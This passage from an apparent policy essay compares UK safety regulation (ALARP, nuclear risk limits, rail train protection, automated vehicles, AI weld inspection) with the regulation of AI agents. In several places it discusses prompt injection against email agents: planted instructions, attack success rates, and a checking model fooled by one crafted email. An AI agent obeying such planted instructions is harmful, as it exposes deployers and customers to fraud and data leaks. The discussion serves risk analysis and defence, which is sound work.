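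Public feeling is part of the explanation. Ministers and their advisers recognised that people regard some disasters, including rail crashes, as so abhorrent that the risk must be reduced whatever the cost. The law was also an obstacle, because Railtrack could impose new safety requirements on the industry only if they passed the test of reasonable practicability. Full protection did not clearly pass. It also needed equipment on both the track and the trains, which belonged to different companies, and the inquiry did not trust such a fragmented industry to install the system by itself. It concluded that the government would have to require the system by regulation, and public subsidy would meet much of the cost.

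HSE's *ALARP SPC 9* (2025) says that a firm comparing the cost of a safeguard with its benefit should take account of the chance of many people dying at once. Wider public concern, such as the loss of confidence in the railway after Ladbroke Grove, should be dealt with in the design of regulations. This division fits the history of train protection. If AI agents caused a public scandal, a regulator would do better to follow it and write a specific rule than to demand a higher disproportion factor from whichever firm it inspected next.

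The Commission for Integrated Transport, a government advisory body, soon objected to the inquiry's timetable. It argued that the first level of the European system would reduce capacity on busy lines and push travellers onto the much more dangerous roads, increasing total deaths. HSE's economic review, *Train Protection*, also advised against the timetable, though it found many weaknesses in the economic analysis by the railway's programme team. The inquiry had good reason to think that voters wanted more than the formula required. But if the Commission was right about the roads, some of the spending would have led to extra road deaths, which nobody would have attributed to railway signalling.

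### Is the price of a life arbitrary?

Some people object to the whole method because they think any price on a life must be arbitrary. The railway's figures give this objection some support. Hansard's *HC Deb 24 July 2002 vol 389 c1243W* (2002) records that HSE stopped encouraging the use of a higher value for rail deaths than the one used for roads, which was £1.14 million in 2000 prices. The value of preventing a death on a train had fallen by more than half, although the harm was the same.

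Defenders of the method reply that it measures what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk, not what a particular person's life is worth. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent, on average, one death. HSE lowered the rail figure after research of this kind and after expert evidence to the Ladbroke Grove inquiry. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* adds that evidence-based values make decisions more consistent, which means more safety work in some areas and less in others. Even without setting a price, a government that spends £10 million to prevent one death on the railway, when the same money would prevent five on the roads, has decided how much to spend on saving a life in each place.

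This is a good answer to the charge that the value of a death is arbitrary, but a weaker answer to the same charge about the disproportion factor. Raising the factor from 2 to 10 changes the result more than switching from the rail value to the road value did, and neither factor came from a survey of what people will pay. Many AI harms have no official value at all. HSE's table runs from death down to cuts and bruises, but it has no entry for a leaked email or a lost job interview. If a regulator wants deployers to do these sums, it will have to publish such values, or each firm will choose its own.

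### What a deployer could put on the scale

John Hendy QC, who represented bereaved families and others involved in the crash, argued at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that Thames Trains could easily have afforded ATP. According to The Independent, he said the company could have paid the whole 20-year cost of equipping its trains between Paddington and Didcot by restricting its profits for two years. This argument fails under HSE's approach, which disregards a firm's ability to pay, whether the firm is profitable or short of money.

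When a firm counts lost output, HSE expects it to separate lost work from delayed work. If an oil company stops a platform to install a safeguard, it can still sell the oil later, so it may count little more than the interest on the delay. Similarly, a deployer whose agent has to wait until morning for someone to approve a payment has mostly delayed the payment. The deployer may count staff time and any permanent loss of business, but it must subtract savings, such as the avoided cost of recovering money sent to fraudsters. It may not count its customers' wasted time, because only the firm's own costs are included.

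A safeguard may also create a new hazard. For example, employees who approve an agent's replies may have to read customers' private letters. A rule modelled on HSE's would require the firm to control that privacy risk separately, and to drop the safeguard if the privacy risk was still greater than the risk the safeguard was meant to reduce.

Common practice among other firms is not in itself a defence. The Southall inquiry found that running trains with the AWS turned off was not uncommon, and the system had been developing almost ten faults a week on Great Western trains. HSE warns that even a universal practice in an industry may fall short of good practice. A deployer could not justify giving an agent access to every mailbox in the company by pointing out that its competitors do the same.

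Most firms never calculate whether a safeguard is worth its cost. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that existing good practice settles the great majority of cases, and that cost-benefit analysis is for those that are complex, novel or highly hazardous. Relevant good practice means safeguards that the regulator already accepts as meeting the legal duty for a given hazard. A firm that adopts them does not normally have to calculate anything, though the duty still applies. A firm that prefers an alternative cannot rely on a calculation unless it shows that the alternative is at least as effective. Even rail companies, which have a long history of agreed standards, find the remaining cases difficult. The rail regulator's review, ORR's *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025), found that most companies test whether a safeguard is reasonably practicable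 but do so inconsistently.

Deployers of AI agents have much less to go on. The six national agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks is sensible but too general for a firm to work out which safeguards would be enough for an agent that reads invoices. Under HSE's approach, a firm without clear good practice to follow has to assess the risk and the options explicitly. A small business with an email agent would then have to do work that HSE seldom asks of a factory. A regulator could spare the business most of that work by listing the safeguards it accepts for common uses, such as having a person approve any payment to a new account. The regulator would have to revise the list often, because a safeguard that is too expensive this year may be a default setting next year.

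## Nuclear power and the limits of tolerable risk

A cost test on its own can leave one person badly exposed. Suppose a factory gives its only near neighbour a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of dying in an accident. At HSE's current value of about £2 million per death, removing that risk is worth £400 a year. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the owner could refuse any safeguard that cost more than £4,000 a year. If 1,000 people lived next door and each faced the same risk, the limit would be £4 million a year, so each of them would be far better protected than the lone neighbour.

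HSE prevents this by applying the cost test only between two limits. Above the upper limit, the owner must reduce the risk whatever the cost. Below the lower limit, inspectors ask for little more.

The limits go back to the public inquiry into plans for Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast. According to HSE, Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, noted that the electricity board's design criteria differed from the nuclear inspectors' safety principles. He also thought the public had too little information to judge the risks, although its opinion ought to "underlie the evaluation of risk". He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk to workers and the public was tolerable. HSE (1988) responded with *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, revised it in 1992, and extended the approach to every industry in 2001.

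The limits are yearly chances of death for one person. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, keeps the 2001 figures:

| Region | Worker | Member of the public | What the regulator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk almost regardless of cost |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
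| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Keep to good practice |

*Nuclear safety*, a factsheet from the engineering institution IET, gives some older figures for comparison. The yearly risk of dying was about 1 in 10,000 on the roads, 1 in 50,000 from accidents at work, and 1 in 200 from smoking ten cigarettes a day. The upper limit for the public was therefore about the same as the risk of dying on the roads. The limit for workers was 50 times the average risk of a fatal accident at work. Someone who worked at that limit for 40 years would have about a 1 in 25 chance of dying from the job. The Independent's *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'* reported that HSE asked new nuclear stations to meet a much stricter limit for the public, 1 in 100,000.

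The factory's neighbour faces a risk of 1 in 5,000, which is above the upper limit. The owner must at least halve that risk before cost can be considered, and then keep reducing it until the next safeguard fails the cost test.

The upper limit allows exceptions. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical hazards, requires action "almost irrespective of cost" when risk exceeds it. But ONR lets an old nuclear plant above the limit keep running if the operator has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce it later. Otherwise, inspectors consider shutting the plant down. The limits guide inspectors and have no legal force of their own, except that regulations cap the radiation dose a person may receive.

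A limit on each person's risk can also fail to guard against disasters, because an accident that would kill hundreds of neighbours at once might be so improbable that each neighbour's own risk looks small. ONR therefore has a separate limit for accidents that would kill 100 or more people. The combined chance of such accidents at a site should not exceed 1 in 100,000 a year, and ONR stops pressing for improvements once it falls to 1 in 10 million a year.

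### How the lower limit became a target

In November 2025 a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton called for a "radical reset" of nuclear regulation. Its report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), argued that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, partly because of excessive caution. It also argued that firms and inspectors had come to focus on the words "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable".

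His clearest example is the radiation target for people living near a nuclear site. ONR derived it in two steps:

1. A yearly risk of death of 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.
2. Each millisievert of radiation (mSv, the usual unit of dose) adds 0.005%, or 50 in a million, to a person's chance of dying of cancer. A risk of 1 in a million therefore corresponds to 0.02 mSv a year.

The second step relies on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, nearly all from natural sources and medical procedures. In Cornwall the average is 8.3 mSv. A single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv, which is four times the annual target.

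Defenders of the target reply that inspectors use it only to decide when to stop asking for more. Fingleton answers that firms tried to meet it because ONR called it a "safety objective" and said it reflected modern standards. ONR had also lowered its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the harm had hardly changed. Fingleton objects to this ratchet, in which success in reducing doses leads to stricter targets.

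He found a similar ratchet in relevant good practice. When a new reactor adopts a better safeguard, inspectors may expect the next one to have it too, even if the risk is no greater. During the assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, some inspectors objected to the position of its spent-fuel pool because operators at Sizewell B, a different type of reactor, could not lift fuel more than 30 cm. One alternative would have needed a ramp 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after considerable delay and expense.

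An AI regulator could easily create the same ratchet. If it set its limit at the attack success rate of the best recent model, every improvement by a leading laboratory would tighten the rule for everybody else. A regulator has good reason to tighten a rule when a safeguard becomes cheaper, because more firms can then reasonably adopt it. A fall in the industry's average attack success rate is a much weaker reason, since it may reflect safeguards that would be too expensive for other firms.

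### Proportionate or grossly disproportionate

The taskforce wanted the government, rather than regulators, to define tolerable risk in the nuclear sector. It also wanted ministers to direct ONR to treat risks in the broadly acceptable region as already low enough, unless ONR had strong reasons to think otherwise. Fingleton argues that tolerability depends on how society values an activity's benefits as well as its risks. A minister can take into account the gas that a reactor would save the country from burning, which an inspector assessing the reactor cannot do.

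Fingleton also recommended dropping gross disproportion altogether, relying partly on Lord Mance's "unjustified gloss" remark in *Baker*. New regulations under the Health and Safety at Work Act would require only that a safeguard be proportionate, judged by the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people it might harm, the cost and difficulty of the safeguard, and whether the safeguard might prevent "a desirable activity". An AI firm would find that last factor very useful, because almost any restriction on an agent stops it from doing something customers want.

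Fingleton makes a strong case against the dose target but a weaker one against gross disproportion. He reports that in practice the nuclear industry uses a disproportion factor of 10 at the upper limit and 1 at the lower limit. A firm may therefore already refuse a safeguard that costs more than it is worth where the risk is very low. Replacing "grossly disproportionate" with "proportionate" would make the most difference near the upper limit, where people are in the greatest danger.

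One of his examples supports this reading. The designers of the same boiling water reactor added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If he means the limit for the public, which is 1 mSv a year, the filters were worth about a penny a year for each person protected. Even with a million people protected and a factor of 10, the existing test would have let the designers leave the filters out if they cost more than about £100,000 a year. Fingleton says that firms often add safeguards because they expect this to be less trouble than arguing with the regulator, and a new definition will not necessarily make them more willing to argue.

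Developers can already use the test to refuse a costly safeguard, as at Sizewell C, the next large station. Scarr (2026), in *Sizewell C*, objects that its platform will stand 7.3 metres above sea level, about half the height of the one at Hinkley Point C. He quotes a document in which raising it to 8.8 metres was rejected as "grossly disproportionate". The cost is blacked out, so outsiders cannot check whether the refusal was justified.

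### What the government had published by December 2026

The UK government accepted the taskforce's recommendations in principle, but *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026) made a milder commitment on gross disproportion. The government would define the term in legislation, after a consultation by the summer, and finish any changes before the end of the year. An independent panel would report by June on how the nuclear sector should apply the tolerability limits. The government ruled out changing the linear model, the legal dose limits or HSE's framework itself.

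The definition will need careful drafting. The policy paper says firms must take a measure if its benefit is not "grossly disproportionate" to its cost. This reverses the test in *Edwards*, where the cost must be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

It is also unclear whether the new definition will apply outside the nuclear industry. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, pointed out that the taskforce's proposal would have important effects well beyond that industry, because it concerned general health and safety law. The UK government has since described its aim as helping nuclear employers, and promised in a statement to Parliament to clarify proportionality "in nuclear" without reducing protection for workers or the public. If the new definition covers only nuclear sites, it will not change the test for other employers, including those that use AI.

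ONR (2026) acted first when it renamed its safety objectives "regulatory focus levels" in a July consultation on its draft principles and told inspectors not to seek further improvements below them. It raised the level for people outside a site from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year. Under the linear model, 0.1 mSv carries a risk of about 1 in 200,000, five times the draft's broadly acceptable level. ONR justified the new figure by citing doses around existing sites, modern designs and the accuracy of measurements at such small doses. These are sensible reasons for deciding where to send inspectors, but they do not show that the public would accept five times the risk.

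The expert panel missed its deadline, and ONR was still waiting for its findings in July. At the end of September, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported an assessment by the Centre for British Progress, a think tank. The think tank found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations and found that the definitions of risk were more than 90 days late. The same day, ONR published a policy explaining that relevant good practice is a regulator's concept that no law prescribes.

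The programme survived a change of both prime minister and chancellor. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) said all the reforms were due to be completed by the end of 2027, and Bradstock (2026), in *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*, reported the same target in November. By early December the government had apparently published neither the panel's findings nor its consultation on gross disproportion, and ONR had not yet issued its final principles. The old limits and the *Edwards* test therefore remained in use.

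### The case against the reforms

*A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers in London, accepts that the present system is slow and complicated but argues that the government is changing the starting point for judging what is proportionate. If ministers describe caution as inefficiency, a safeguard that once looked normal starts to look excessive, although nobody has shown that the danger is smaller. The paper also warns that "strategic direction" from ministers could weaken regulators who are supposed to be independent of political and economic pressure.

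This is a fair warning, but it is hard to reconcile with Layfield's view that public opinion should underlie the limits. An elected government has a better claim than an inspector to decide how much risk is tolerable. The danger is greater when ministers influence individual cases. A minister who sets the limit publicly, before anyone applies for a licence, has less opportunity to favour a particular project.

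Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex think the reforms rest on assumption instead of evidence. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they complain that the taskforce took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given and never compared it with cheaper alternatives. If wind and solar could supply the same electricity at lower cost, the benefits of nuclear power would be a poor reason to tolerate more risk from it. They also object that the taskforce criticised how firms apply ALARP without making its evidence easy to check. Fingleton acknowledges that he left out direct references to consultation responses and the evidence behind his case studies, partly so that people would speak openly. Without those references, readers cannot tell how typical the 230-metre ramp was.

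AI companies will make similar arguments about benefits. A regulator that allows extra risk because an AI agent is useful should ask how much of that usefulness would remain with narrower permissions or with ordinary software.

### An American plan to keep only the limits

The United States is considering a different change. Fingleton notes that a presidential order on reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, signalled a move away from the linear model and from "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), the international radiation-protection rule that ONR regards as broadly equivalent to ALARP. In 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA.

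The case for replacing the duty to keep reducing doses with a fixed limit begins with doubts about very small doses. Some critics of the linear model believe that radiation is harmless below a certain threshold, in which case money spent on reducing doses further is wasted. A fixed limit would also be easier for a company to follow. However, the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries follow, accepts that the effects of low doses are uncertain but still considers the linear model the best tool available. It is still reasonable to require cheap safeguards against an uncertain harm, though not extravagant spending.

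The effect of removing ALARA would also depend on the dose limits that remained. A British worker may receive up to 20 mSv a year, which under the linear model carries a risk of 1 in 1,000, HSE's upper limit for workers. The American limit is 50 mSv, which implies a risk of 1 in 400. If the NRC kept that limit and removed ALARA, an employer could lawfully expose workers to a risk that HSE considers unacceptable, even if better shielding would cost very little. Regulators need both a limit, to protect people like the lone neighbour, and a cost test, to protect workers like these.

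### Could a regulator set such limits for AI?

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung made the first full proposal for AI risk thresholds in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold sets how much risk is too much. For example, it might require that a model not add more than a given number of percentage points to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Most AI companies instead use capability thresholds, which require stronger safeguards once a model can do a specified thing, such as help a novice make a biological weapon.

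The three authors think risk thresholds are better founded, because a capability matters only if it leads to harm. But nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably enough to base decisions directly on those estimates. The authors therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They argue that regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable. For now, companies largely decide this themselves, even under the EU's code for general-purpose AI.

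The difficulty is worst for the largest possible harms. Engineers usually calculate risk by multiplying the probability of an event by its severity. A 2026 paper on safety cases for frontier AI (structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough) points out that a catastrophic outcome makes severity appear infinite. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so the calculated risk is the same whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 billion. The calculation would then justify any safeguard at any cost, and could not help anyone choose between two safeguards.

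One reply is to give the severity a finite value. At £2 million per death, the loss of all 8 billion people alive would come to £16 quadrillion. People who also count future generations would reach a much higher figure. If an AI system had a 1 in a billion chance each year of killing everyone alive, the expected loss would be £16 million a year. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, it would be £16 trillion. The expected loss therefore depends on a probability that nobody knows to within a factor of a million.

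A regulator that sets a limit on the probability of a catastrophe doesn't have to multiply that probability by the harm, but someone still has to show that the system meets the limit. ONR's limit for accidents killing 100 people is 1 in 100,000 a year. If the limit fell in proportion as deaths rose to 8 billion, it would be about 1 in 8 trillion a year, and no test of an AI system could demonstrate a probability that low.

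Nuclear engineers cannot observe the rarest accidents, so they estimate the chance that each pump, valve or backup generator will fail, often from long records, and combine the results. If two independent barriers each fail once in 100 demands, both will fail about once in 10,000. AI safeguards may not be independent. A firm might use a second language model to check the instructions that reach the first, but one cleverly written email could deceive both. Multiplying their failure rates would then understate the chance that both fail.

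ONR has a more useful approach when the probability is unknown. Where the hazard is high or the risk uncertain, it allows inspectors to concentrate mainly on what could happen instead of how often. It expects operators to show that accidents that would release large amounts of radioactivity are either physically impossible or extremely unlikely "with a high degree of confidence". David C's advice to assume that an attacker controls every tool the model can operate follows the same logic. If an email agent cannot send money, nobody needs to estimate how often an attacker could persuade it to.

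This works for an agent whose tools a deployer can remove. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model that may help someone design a weapon, because the dangerous ability is inside the model and the provider may not know how to remove it. For such a model, a capability threshold is probably the best substitute for a numerical limit, as long as the regulator remembers that passing a capability test is not evidence of a particular yearly risk.

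### Attack rates, stolen money and leaked data

The harms from an ordinary email agent are smaller, but its attack success rate can't be compared directly with HSE's limits, which are yearly chances of death for one person. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. It doesn't measure how many attempts are made or how much harm follows. Suppose each planted instruction has a 2% chance of working, independently of the others. An agent that receives ten in a year has about an 18% chance of obeying at least one, and an agent that receives 1,000 will almost certainly obey at least one. The attacker decides how many to send, and an agent known to be an easy target will probably receive more.

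To estimate yearly risk from an attack rate, a deployer would also need to know how often a successful attack causes a loss, how large the loss is and who bears it. Two firms could use the same model, with the same attack rate, and expose people to very different risks because one firm's agent can only draft replies and the other's can change a supplier's bank details.

Converting the loss into deaths does not solve this. At £2 million per death, a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying is worth about £200, so a customer who lost £200 to fraud every year would be at HSE's upper limit for the public. But a bank can refund £200, and a customer might reasonably accept the occasional loss in return for a cheaper service. The conversion gives such an odd result because HSE's upper limit marks a risk that nobody should have to bear for other people's benefit, rather than setting a price.

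The harm from leaked data is even harder to put on a single scale. Most people would suffer little if an agent revealed their home address, but someone hiding from a violent former partner could die. An average across all customers would obscure that person's risk, just as a cost test overlooks the lone neighbour. One leak may also harm a million people slightly, so a limit on each individual's risk would miss most of the total harm, as it does for a large nuclear accident.

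A regulator could still borrow the form of the nuclear limits without the numbers. It could set an upper limit for severe, irreversible losses, such as the exposure of a protected address, and a separate limit for events that affect many people at once. It could also announce a lower limit and leave firms alone when the risk falls below it, as it would for uses where the worst outcome is a badly worded draft. Where the regulator could not estimate a yearly probability, it could define the upper limit by what an AI agent can do, for example by forbidding the agent to pay a new account without a person's approval.

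Any limit based on a yearly average would also need a rule for short periods of high risk. When attackers discover a method that works, an agent may be highly vulnerable for a few days until the provider updates the model, and the yearly average might make those days look harmless. ONR does not let nuclear operators justify a dangerous period solely on the grounds that it is short or that the average risk is low, and it expects them to plan beforehand how they will recover control. An AI deployer would similarly need to be able to switch the agent off, or restrict it to read-only access, on the day the attack becomes known.

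## Weld inspection and self-driving cars judged against human performance

British employers who use AI at work already owe the duty that the Coal Board failed to meet. HSE points out in its published approach to AI that health and safety law sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them, so it applies whatever technology a firm uses. A firm whose AI affects safety at work must assess the risk and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable, and this "should include addressing cyber security threats". The owner of a warehouse robot therefore has to consider the risk that someone will plant an instruction for it. HSE planned new guidance for 2026/27, but its published approach contains no figures or list of accepted safeguards.

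The Australian state of New South Wales has put a similar duty into statute. *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, a guide from the state regulator SafeWork NSW, defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". A business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of such a system does not put workers' health and safety at risk. A separate duty covers systems that allocate work. The Act received assent in February 2026, but its main duties had not taken effect by April. Most of the changes cannot start until at least a month after the regulator issues guidelines, according to *New AI related changes to NSW work health and safety laws*, a note by the law firm Mallesons. The general duty already covered risks from a firm's equipment and methods, so the new wording mainly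 stops employers from arguing that the duty does not cover software.

Neither regulator tells a firm how reliable an AI system has to be. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a study for HSE, collected 247 industrial uses of AI. One firm reported that GPT-4 wrote its safety documents with more than 90% accuracy and that managers then checked them. That could be an improvement if the managers used to make more mistakes when they wrote the documents themselves, even though it sounds poor for a safety document. Many people would naturally accept an AI system that does the job at least as well as a person.

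### When an AI system may read X-rays of welds

A hidden weld defect can eventually make a pipeline leak or a pressure vessel burst, so inspectors look for defects on X-rays. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) asked in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* when a firm could give this work to an image-recognition model. Three of the five researchers list HSE as an affiliation.

They define model risk as the expected cost of using the model. For a weld in a given condition, the calculation is:

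model risk = sum, over all the model's possible answers, of (chance of that answer × cost of acting on it)

The researchers assumed that about three-quarters of failures would be minor, costing around £50,000, and that the rest would be much worse. On their figures, leaving a crack unrepaired costs about £49,000 on average. If the model has a 4.4% chance of classifying a cracked weld as sound, that risk adds about £2,150 to the expected cost of each cracked weld.

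They tested the model on 246 images. It called 2 of 64 cracked welds sound, along with 7 of 45 welds with porosity (gas bubbles in the metal). It recognised all 60 welds with lack of penetration, in which the weld metal has not filled the joint. It also reported defects in 5 of 77 sound welds. The researchers then compared three ways of working:

1. An inspector reads every X-ray, at £350 each.
2. The model reads every X-ray, and the firm repairs whatever defects it reports.
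3. The model reads every X-ray, and an inspector checks those on which it reports a crack or lack of penetration.

The expected cost per X-ray, including repairs and later failures, depends on the true condition of the weld:

| True condition | Inspector | Model | Model with inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
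| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The mixed option is cheapest for sound welds and the inspector is cheapest for every kind of defect, so the choice depends on the share of welds that are sound. If all the defects are cracks, the mixed option costs less than the inspector when more than 87.2% of welds are sound. The threshold is 82.4% if all the defects are porosity and about 84.5% if the three kinds of defect are equally common. For example, on a project with 900 sound welds and 100 cracked ones, the inspector would cost £450,000 and the mixed option about £384,000.

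The mixed option offers less protection than it seems to, because the inspector sees only the X-rays that the model has flagged as serious. He can cancel an unnecessary repair but cannot catch a crack that the model has missed. On cracked welds, the mixed option therefore costs more than the model alone, because the firm pays for the extra reading and misses the same cracks. A human approval step has the same weakness if the AI system selects which cases the human sees.

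The model missed none of the 60 welds with lack of penetration, but its estimated chance of missing the next one is still 1 in 64, because 60 images are too few to rule out a miss. The researchers also calculated that, for 100 X-rays showing lack of penetration, further testing would be worth at most £5,107. They consider model risk ALARP when further testing would cost more than it is worth.

HSE's test is stricter than the study's thresholds because of the disproportion factor. With a factor of 2, a firm would count the cost of failures from missed cracks twice, and could stop having an inspector read every X-ray only if at least about 93% of welds were sound, rather than 87%. With a factor of 10, nearly 99% would have to be sound. A firm that relied on the study's thresholds could therefore adopt the model too early.

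Di Francesco and colleagues also assume that inspectors never make mistakes. They call this unrealistic but chose it because it gives the model the hardest comparison. If inspectors missed cracks as often as the model did, the model alone would be cheaper than the inspector on cracked welds as well as sound ones. A firm would need to measure its own inspectors' error rate and keep measuring it after introducing the model, because an inspector who reads only a few X-rays a week may get worse at reading them. Firms surveyed by Chambers and colleagues reported over-reliance on AI and loss of skill among the risks.

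### What a self-driving car has to match

Parliament chose to compare self-driving cars with human drivers. Under section 1 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle drives itself safely if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard". Section 2 requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of the principles for judging this. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

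The choice followed a four-year review by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law. Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2020), a consultation paper, considered making vehicles as safe as reasonably practicable, alongside three comparisons with human drivers, and discussed a blend of all four. The commissions asked for views on reasonable practicability in a separate question. When they asked which standard was most appropriate, they offered only the human comparisons. The joint report that they published in January 2022, available from the Scottish Law Commission, gives the 89 responses:

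| Preferred standard | Responses |
|---|---|
| As safe as a competent and careful driver | 22 |
| As safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through his own fault | 5 |
| Safer overall than the average driver | 24 |
| A variation or another approach | 38 |

Developers tended to favour the average driver as the benchmark, arguing that a car only slightly safer than that would already save lives, and that under a higher standard more people would die while everyone waited for better technology. But the average includes people who drive drunk, distracted or disqualified. Most drivers injure nobody in a given year, so a typical driver is considerably safer than the average suggests. The commissions also pointed out that a low standard would accept an occasional crash as bad as one caused by a drunk driver, even though a court might send a human driver to prison for it.

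The fault-based standard is easier to turn into software. Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology, has written mathematical rules for safe speeds and distances. Under its rules, a car that hits a child who runs out from between parked cars is not responsible if it was going at a reasonable speed and braked as soon as it detected the child. Courts expect more of human drivers. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a driver doing 50 mph on a road with a 60 mph limit hit a girl who stepped out from behind a school minibus. He was liable because he had not slowed down for the stationary bus and was not keeping a proper lookout. Software can follow every rule its developers wrote and still miss a warning like the stationary bus.

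Nobody who responded to the commissions argued that the economic benefits of self-driving cars would justify more road injuries. Beyond that, the commissions thought the choice of benchmark was political and that ministers should make it. The government of the time then proposed the careful and competent driver as the benchmark, and 56% of respondents to its proposal agreed. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that the law already uses this benchmark to judge whether a person is driving safely.

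Section 2 would also allow a higher standard. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, proposes equivalence to careful and competent drivers. It argues that this standard is already above the average driver's performance, and that a draft United Nations regulation uses it too, so manufacturers would not have to meet a separate British requirement. The department also found no agreed way to define or measure a higher standard, and feared that trying to do so would delay safer cars.

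The consultation sets out ten draft principles, such as responding to hazards early and taking particular care around vulnerable road users. None contains a numerical target, because the department does not expect British trials to produce enough data for one in the next few years. According to an American estimate cited by the commissions, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that it caused 20% fewer deaths than the average American driver. By January 2025 the American robotaxi company Waymo had driven 56.7 million miles with no human at the wheel. That was less than a hundredth of the distance in the estimate, but it was enough to show an 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes, which are more common than fatal ones.

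The department would therefore judge a car mainly by how it behaves in tests and trials. It believes if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This is plausible for ordinary hazards, but it may fail if cars make mistakes that no careful person would make, because an examiner might not think to test for them. Deaths and injuries after deployment will be better evidence, and the Act requires ministers to report on the fleet's performance every year.

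The statement was still a draft in early December 2026. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) reports that ministers plan to lay a final version before Parliament in 2027. It takes effect only if both Houses approve it, and until then ministers cannot use the Act to authorise any vehicle. The industry body ITS UK supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). MPs have since debated the subject, and the motor industry's professional body then called for compulsory competence standards for technicians who work on driverless vehicles (Salisbury, 2026, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*).

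### Where the human benchmark and ALARP disagree

A human benchmark can let a manufacturer skip a cheap safety improvement. Suppose careful drivers would cause ten deaths over a certain distance and a self-driving fleet causes nine. A better sensor costing £1 million would prevent three of the nine. HSE values preventing a death at about £2 million, so the benefit is about £6 million and ALARP would require the sensor. The human benchmark would not, because the fleet is already safer than the drivers. The department's draft goes slightly further than the benchmark, since one of its principles includes "seeking to minimise risk" to everyone on the road, but it does not specify how much a manufacturer must spend to do this.

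ALARP can also allow a machine that performs worse than a person, if employing the person would cost far too much for the harm prevented. On the weld study's figures, a firm whose welds are 99% sound could stop having an inspector read every X-ray, even with a disproportion factor of 10, although the model would miss some cracks the inspector would find. HSE could still object if it regarded reading by a qualified inspector as relevant good practice. That objection is weaker where people have never done the job thoroughly.

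The fair comparison is between the whole job as people do it now and the whole job as the firm would do it with AI, so it may also be a mistake to insist that the machine match a person on every decision. Standards for storage tanks require X-rays of anything from 1% to 100% of the welds, depending on the weld and the steel. If a firm X-rays one weld in ten, a perfect inspector will find about 10 out of every 100 cracked welds. If a cheap model made it affordable to X-ray all of them, the model would find about 97, even though it is worse than the inspector at reading any one image.

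A regulator could combine the two tests, much as nuclear regulators combine a limit with a duty to keep reducing risk. The firm would first have to show that the job as a whole was at least as safe as when competent people did it, and then that the remaining risk was as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The regulator would need to specify which people it meant, since the average driver, the careful driver and the perfect inspector would set very different standards. The same question would arise for an email agent that replaced a human assistant.

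### Mistakes that an attacker chooses

Both tests depend on error rates staying roughly the same between the test and the real job. If a model misses 3 cracks in 100, the firm can expect it to miss about 3 of the next 100, provided that the new welds resemble the old ones. Because conditions may change, Di Francesco and colleagues recommend monitoring for gradual drift. Cracks form for reasons unrelated to the model, but an attacker can raise the error rate by finding inputs that the model gets wrong and supplying more of them.

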